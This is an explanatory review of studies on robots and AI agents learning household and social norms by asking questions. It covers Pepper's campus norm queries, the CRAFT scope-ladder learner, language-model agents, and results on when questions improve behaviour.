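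Ideally, real people would answer the robot's questions, because being asked can change how they behave afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed text from an AI assistant that sometimes contained an error. When the assistant had first asked clarifying questions, they agreed with the faulty paragraph 66% of the time, compared with 57% when it hadn't. They also pointed out the error less often, 30% of the time instead of 38%. Perhaps the questions made the assistant seem to have understood. If parents react to a robot in the same way, it will receive fewer corrections after asking questions, an effect that a simulation with perfect feedback can't reproduce.

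### Asking in libraries and kitchens

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had Pepper, a physical humanoid robot, learn norms by asking. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each place, Pepper looked around, guessed what kind of place it was in, and asked for the correct label. It guessed right in eight of the ten.

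Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there. It chose at random from six actions: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking around. An experimenter typed the answers, which followed the results of earlier norm studies. Three questions took about ten seconds.

Pepper stored each answer for the whole category, so an answer in one library applied to all libraries. It used the same kind of interval as Sarathy and colleagues, but a single yes set the interval to [1, 1] and a single no set it to [0, 0], leaving no uncertainty.

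By the end, Pepper had norms for 24 of the 30 combinations of action and category. Six questions per category would have been just enough to cover all six actions, but because Pepper chose its questions at random, it sometimes asked about the same action in both places. It never found out whether it could walk around in a library, for example.

Pepper asked twice whether it could talk quietly in a library. The experimenter said no in the first library and yes in the second, so the interval became [0, 0.5]. Five other intervals also show conflicting answers. If Pepper used all 30 of its questions, exactly six were repeats, and each repeat got an answer that contradicted the first.

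Perhaps "library" and "classroom" were too broad as scopes for these norms, or perhaps the experimenter's answers reflected disagreement among the people in the earlier studies. Either way, Pepper was too sure of the norms it had asked about only once.

The study shows that a robot can collect norms quickly by asking. It doesn't show how much the questions improved Pepper's behaviour, because Ayub and Wagner tested no version that learned another way and left acting on the norms to future work. They also fixed the scope of every answer in advance, so Pepper couldn't learn that two libraries differ.

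### How the CRAFT robot extends a verdict

Zhang and colleagues came much closer to a fair test with CRAFT, their framework for learning unstated requirements. In each job, the robot either chooses one action from a list, such as putting an object in a particular place, or holds off. Only if it completes an action is it told whether the action was acceptable, and it isn't told why.

Their main learner, which they call the scope ladder, estimates the probability that each action is acceptable. It has three ways of doing so:

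- The rule learner updates the weights on its candidate rules with Bayes' rule, assuming that 5% of verdicts are wrong. Its estimate for an action is the total weight of the rules that accept it.
- A linear model estimates whether each action is acceptable from facts about the scene, such as where objects are. It can pick up some requirements that are not among the candidate rules.
- The memory finds the three most similar scenes in which the robot received a verdict on the same action, and gives the closest ones the most say.

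If the robot has already received a verdict on an action in a nearly identical scene, the ladder uses only the memory's estimate. Otherwise, it takes a weighted average of the three estimates. The weights start at 0.6 for the rule learner and 0.2 for each of the others. After each verdict, the ladder multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor had given to the verdict, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

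For example, suppose the rule learner gave the first verdict a probability of 0.8, the linear model 0.25 and the memory 0.4. Multiplying these by the predictors' earlier weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives 0.48, 0.05 and 0.08, which are then scaled to sum to 1, making the new weights 0.79, 0.08 and 0.13. The ladder learns how far to extend verdicts at a site by tracking which predictor does best there.

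Using the answer stored in memory for familiar scenes guards against perception errors. If the robot's camera gives the wrong position for an object, the rule learner may produce the wrong answer for a scene whose right answer is already stored. In tests where many scenes recurred, giving memory priority raised the average score per job from 0.656 to 0.699.

The robot takes the action with the highest probability, or holds off if that probability is below 0.5. If it is allowed to ask questions, it asks when the highest probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. It can ask up to three questions per site, and each answer covers every action on the menu.

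The robot earns 1 point for an acceptable action, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.5 for asking a question. If it had only one possible action and one job, asking would never raise its expected score under this scoring. A question helps most when the action has a 0.5 probability of being acceptable, and even then the expected gain of 0.5 points only offsets the penalty for asking. The robot can benefit from asking only because the answer may reveal another acceptable action or help with later jobs.

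### What questions added at 150 simulated sites

Zhang and colleagues tested the learner at 150 simulated sites, each with a hidden requirement. The robot did 40 jobs per site. In the first four it received a verdict on every action without having to ask, and the remaining 36 counted towards its score. In one condition every scene was new, and in the other about 62% of jobs repeated an earlier scene. The researchers also removed the hidden requirement's whole family of rules from the robot's list, so the correct rule was never on it.

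This experiment meets the conditions for a fair test because the robot faces new scenes, loses a point for a wrong action, and earns no point when it refuses needlessly. The researchers also ran the same learners with and without questions. The table compares the main learner with one that only remembers past verdicts.

| Learner | Scenes | Score per job | Acceptable actions in 36 jobs | Wrong actions per 100 jobs | Questions in 36 jobs |
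|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main learner | new | 0.564 | 24.7 | 12.4 | none |
| Main learner, can ask | new | 0.583 | 25.8 | 11.1 | 1.65 |
| Memory only | new | 0.490 | 23.1 | 15.1 | none |
| Memory only, can ask | new | 0.532 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 2.79 |
| Main learner | often repeated | 0.650 | 25.9 | 6.9 | none |
| Main learner, can ask | often repeated | 0.681 | 27.1 | 5.2 | 1.31 |
| Memory only | often repeated | 0.597 | 24.9 | 9.4 | none |
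| Memory only, can ask | often repeated | 0.651 | 27.1 | 7.1 | 2.15 |

Both learners did better when they could ask, but the gains were modest. In new scenes, the main learner earned about 0.7 more points over 36 jobs, after deducting points for its questions. It completed about one more job acceptably, and its wrong actions fell from about 4.5 to 4.0.

In new scenes, the memory-only learner gained roughly twice as much from asking as the main learner, mainly because it asked more questions. Before subtracting the penalty for asking, each question added about 1.0 point for the memory-only learner and 0.9 for the main learner. The memory-only learner relies on similar past cases, so it was often unsure in new scenes and used almost all of its three questions. The main learner could extend earlier verdicts to many of those scenes, so it needed to ask less.

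In new scenes, generalising also helped more than asking questions. The main learner scored 0.564 without questions, while the memory-only learner scored 0.532 with them. With many repeated scenes, the two learners were practically tied.

Accurate perception helped more than asking did. In another comparison, a version of the learner without the memory scored 0.131 higher in new scenes when it received the true facts about each scene instead of the camera's estimates, about seven times what the main learner gained from asking. Likewise, a robot vacuum might benefit more from a reliable way to tell whether someone is asleep than from another question about the norm.

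The benefit of asking also depends on how bad mistakes are. If we score the main learner's results in new scenes with the nursery's values, which subtract 5 points for a wrong action and 0.3 for a question, its total over 36 jobs rises from about 2.4 points without questions to 5.3 with them. This is only an illustration, because a robot built for those values would hold off more often. Zhang and colleagues tried a study with more harmful mistakes, but it failed its own validity check, and they make no claims about safety.

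The simulated person always gave correct verdicts, including on every action the robot asked about. A real parent would miss some rooms, which would make each question less useful. On the other hand, a real parent might give a reason, such as "because the baby's asleep", which the simulated person never did.

### Better timing and changed rules

The researchers also tried a more sophisticated way of choosing when to ask, based partly on how widely the answer might apply. It did no better than the plain uncertainty band in their development tests.

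The earlier argument that choosing the right question matters can still hold despite this result, because the robot in CRAFT mainly chooses *when* to ask. Every question it asks has the same form and reveals the verdict on every action in the scene. A vacuum cleaner has more to gain from choosing well, since it has to choose between questions as different as Q1 and Q2. The result suggests, however, that elaborate calculations about timing may not be worth the effort.

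Asking questions also did little to help when rules changed. At some sites, the researchers changed the hidden requirement halfway through without telling the robot. When scenes recurred, the main learner's memories of the old rule caused mistakes. Without questions, it scored 0.298 after the change, slightly below the memory-only learner's 0.317. With questions, the two scored about the same. In new scenes, where old memories didn't interfere, the main learner scored 0.167 higher than the memory-only learner when both asked questions.

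A small demonstration with a simulated robot arm shows how the failure happens. The arm had to put a bowl on a white plate for six jobs and on a blue plate for the next six. It asked one question, in the first job, and chose the white plate in all five of the early jobs it completed. After the change, it failed to find the bowl in three jobs and still put it on the white plate in the other three, without asking. Its confidence had fallen only to about 0.84, which is above the 0.75 threshold for asking.

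Bayes' rule helps explain this. If the robot assumes that 5% of verdicts are wrong, each verdict that contradicts the old rule and fits the new one multiplies the new rule's odds against the old one by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. If the old rule is ahead by a million to one, the new rule needs five such verdicts to overtake it, and the arm received only three.

The researchers also had the robot ask after an error, or when a verdict contradicted an earlier one from the same scene, but neither helped it recover. Discarding old approvals that a new verdict contradicted closed only about 5% of the gap between the main learner and a robot that knew the new rule.

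### Language-model agents in the same task

Current language models might do better than a hand-written list of rules, so Zhang and colleagues compared their learner with three agents that used GPT-6.1 Sol. One kept examples of past verdicts and could edit its own notes about the rules. The other two adapted published systems: DROC, which turns corrections into reusable knowledge, and CarryOn, which keeps memories of the user and the scene.

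A simulated robot had to choose which of three or four objects to push. Each agent did 120 scored jobs across six sites, and the hidden requirement changed at three of them. Every agent could ask up to three questions per site. The CarryOn comparison used a new set of scenes, so the main learner appears twice.

| Agent | Acceptable jobs, out of 120 | Wrong actions attempted | Questions | Acceptable jobs after a change, out of 30 | Decisions that ran out of time |
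|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main learner | 96 | 13 | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with examples and notes | 94 | 9 | 11 | 23 | 7 |
| DROC adaptation | 93 | 13 | 12 | 19 | 0 |
| Main learner, new scenes | 96 | 12 | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| CarryOn adaptation, new scenes | 90 | 9 | 17 | 22 | 9 |

The main learner completed slightly more jobs and asked fewer questions than the agent with notes and the CarryOn adaptation. Those two attempted fewer wrong actions and did better after a change, perhaps because they could rewrite a note or a memory as soon as a verdict contradicted it. They also failed some jobs because they exceeded the 60-second limit on a decision, which a faster model would avoid. With only six sites in each set of scenes, the small differences between agents could easily be due to chance.

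The agent with notes asks more questions than the main learner and makes fewer mistakes, so which one is better depends on how many points are deducted for each question and each mistake. If a wrong action loses 1 point, the agent with notes scores higher if a question loses less than 0.4 points and lower if it loses more. With the nursery's values, it would score about 51 points to the main learner's 34, so it would suit a family with a light-sleeping baby better.

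The comparison doesn't show how much any of these agents gained from asking, because the researchers didn't run them without questions.

### Generalising from a single correction

Two other recent studies tested what robots and models learn from people's reactions when they can't ask anything.

In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) had 12 people correct a robot arm that was packing a container. The arm placed an object next to two others, and the person corrected the placement once, either by instructing a human expert who controlled the arm or by speaking to a simple voice agent. The researchers then rearranged the other two objects, and the arm had to apply the correction to the new layout. Each person did this for three preferences: protecting a fragile object, packing objects tightly or loosely, and putting related objects together.

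The quality of the protective placements didn't change significantly after the rearrangement, whichever method people had used. Compactness scores rose. The arm had learned nothing new in between, so the new layout must have suited the stored correction better. This is a good reason to test a learned rule in several new situations instead of one.

For related objects, the quality fell significantly after corrections through the voice agent, but not after corrections through the expert. When someone said "Group it with Object 2", the voice agent stored a direction and distance from Object 2, but not the reason for the placement, which was that the two objects belonged together. Once the objects had moved, the same direction and distance could leave the object closer to something unrelated.

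The arm never asked a question, and Kotapati and colleagues recommend that future systems clarify or confirm what the person wants. But asking wouldn't have been enough here, because the system had no way to store an answer like "Keep those two together wherever they are". Similarly, a vacuum cleaner that could store only lists of rooms couldn't store "wherever someone's asleep".

The study also tested the arm only in new layouts where the same preference still held. The test could therefore measure how well the arm applied the preference, but not whether it would over-generalise by using the preference where it should not.

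NormGym, the simulated community described earlier, did not allow questions either. Li and colleagues found that the stronger models' beliefs about the norm improved quickly in the first 50 of 200 steps but little after that, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply.

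What they did learn carried over fairly well to new places. Claude Opus 5's success rate was only four percentage points lower on an unfamiliar layout than on a familiar one.

The tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol received the norm roughly show how much a perfect answer could help. The table shows how often the model completed its task without a violation on familiar layouts, for four kinds of norm.

| Kind of norm | Worked out the norm itself | Received the norm |
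|---|---|---|
| Where agents may go | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| How or when they may move | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| How they must queue | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Who may use which seats or doors | 48.5% | 84.8% |

The model gained most on queueing norms, which depend on where everyone else is standing. A home robot may also gain most from asking about norms that depend on other people, since it can't easily learn them by trial and error. But the model received a complete and correct statement of the norm. A parent's answer to one question would usually contain much less information, so the benefit would be smaller.

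A system can sometimes do without questions by revising its guess after each correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports a study in which 12 people typed corrections to FLEX. FLEX kept performing well after it had learned what they wanted, while the rival systems got worse because they accumulated irrelevant features. Relying on corrections works when someone is there to correct each mistake and the mistakes do little harm.

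### When asking helps most

The measured benefits of asking range from very large to almost none. Questions greatly improved COIN, which identifies the owners of household objects, but barely changed the final household test score of Liang and colleagues' agent, which already received corrections. CRAFT's main learner, which received a verdict on every action it completed, also gained little.

The benefit of asking probably depends mainly on what else the robot can learn from. Without questions, COIN had to guess owners from descriptions and past use, and nobody told it when it was wrong. The other two systems would have discovered many of their mistakes without asking. The tasks and scoring also differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit this explanation.

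The way a robot asks can matter as much as whether it asks. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. The arm had already learned from demonstrations that didn't account for one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. It then asked for more demonstrations in three ways. The table shows how its score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

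| How the arm asked for more demonstrations | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The changes are small, but the difference between naming the feature and either alternative was statistically significant. People had more to do in all three cases, and in two of them the arm ended up slightly worse than before. Naming the feature also let the arm give more weight to what people showed it about that feature, so the improvement came from both the question's wording and how the arm used the answer. The researchers chose the feature for the arm to name, so a robot that had to identify it itself would probably gain less.

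Questions can also reveal that a rule is too broad even when the mistake would otherwise have caused the robot no problems. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025) describes a program that learns the rules of puzzles and timetables from examples. The program then asks questions to test its general rules, and it can narrow a rule that is too broad instead of discarding it. On an exam timetable with 50 examples, it asked 25 questions to check its general rules and another 30 to learn the rest. A simpler method also found the correct rules with only 30 questions in total, but it couldn't guarantee that they were correct.

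A family wouldn't answer 25 questions just to be sure the vacuum cleaner had the right rule. But one or two questions about the jobs it has been refusing make sense, because nobody is likely to complain about a needless refusal.
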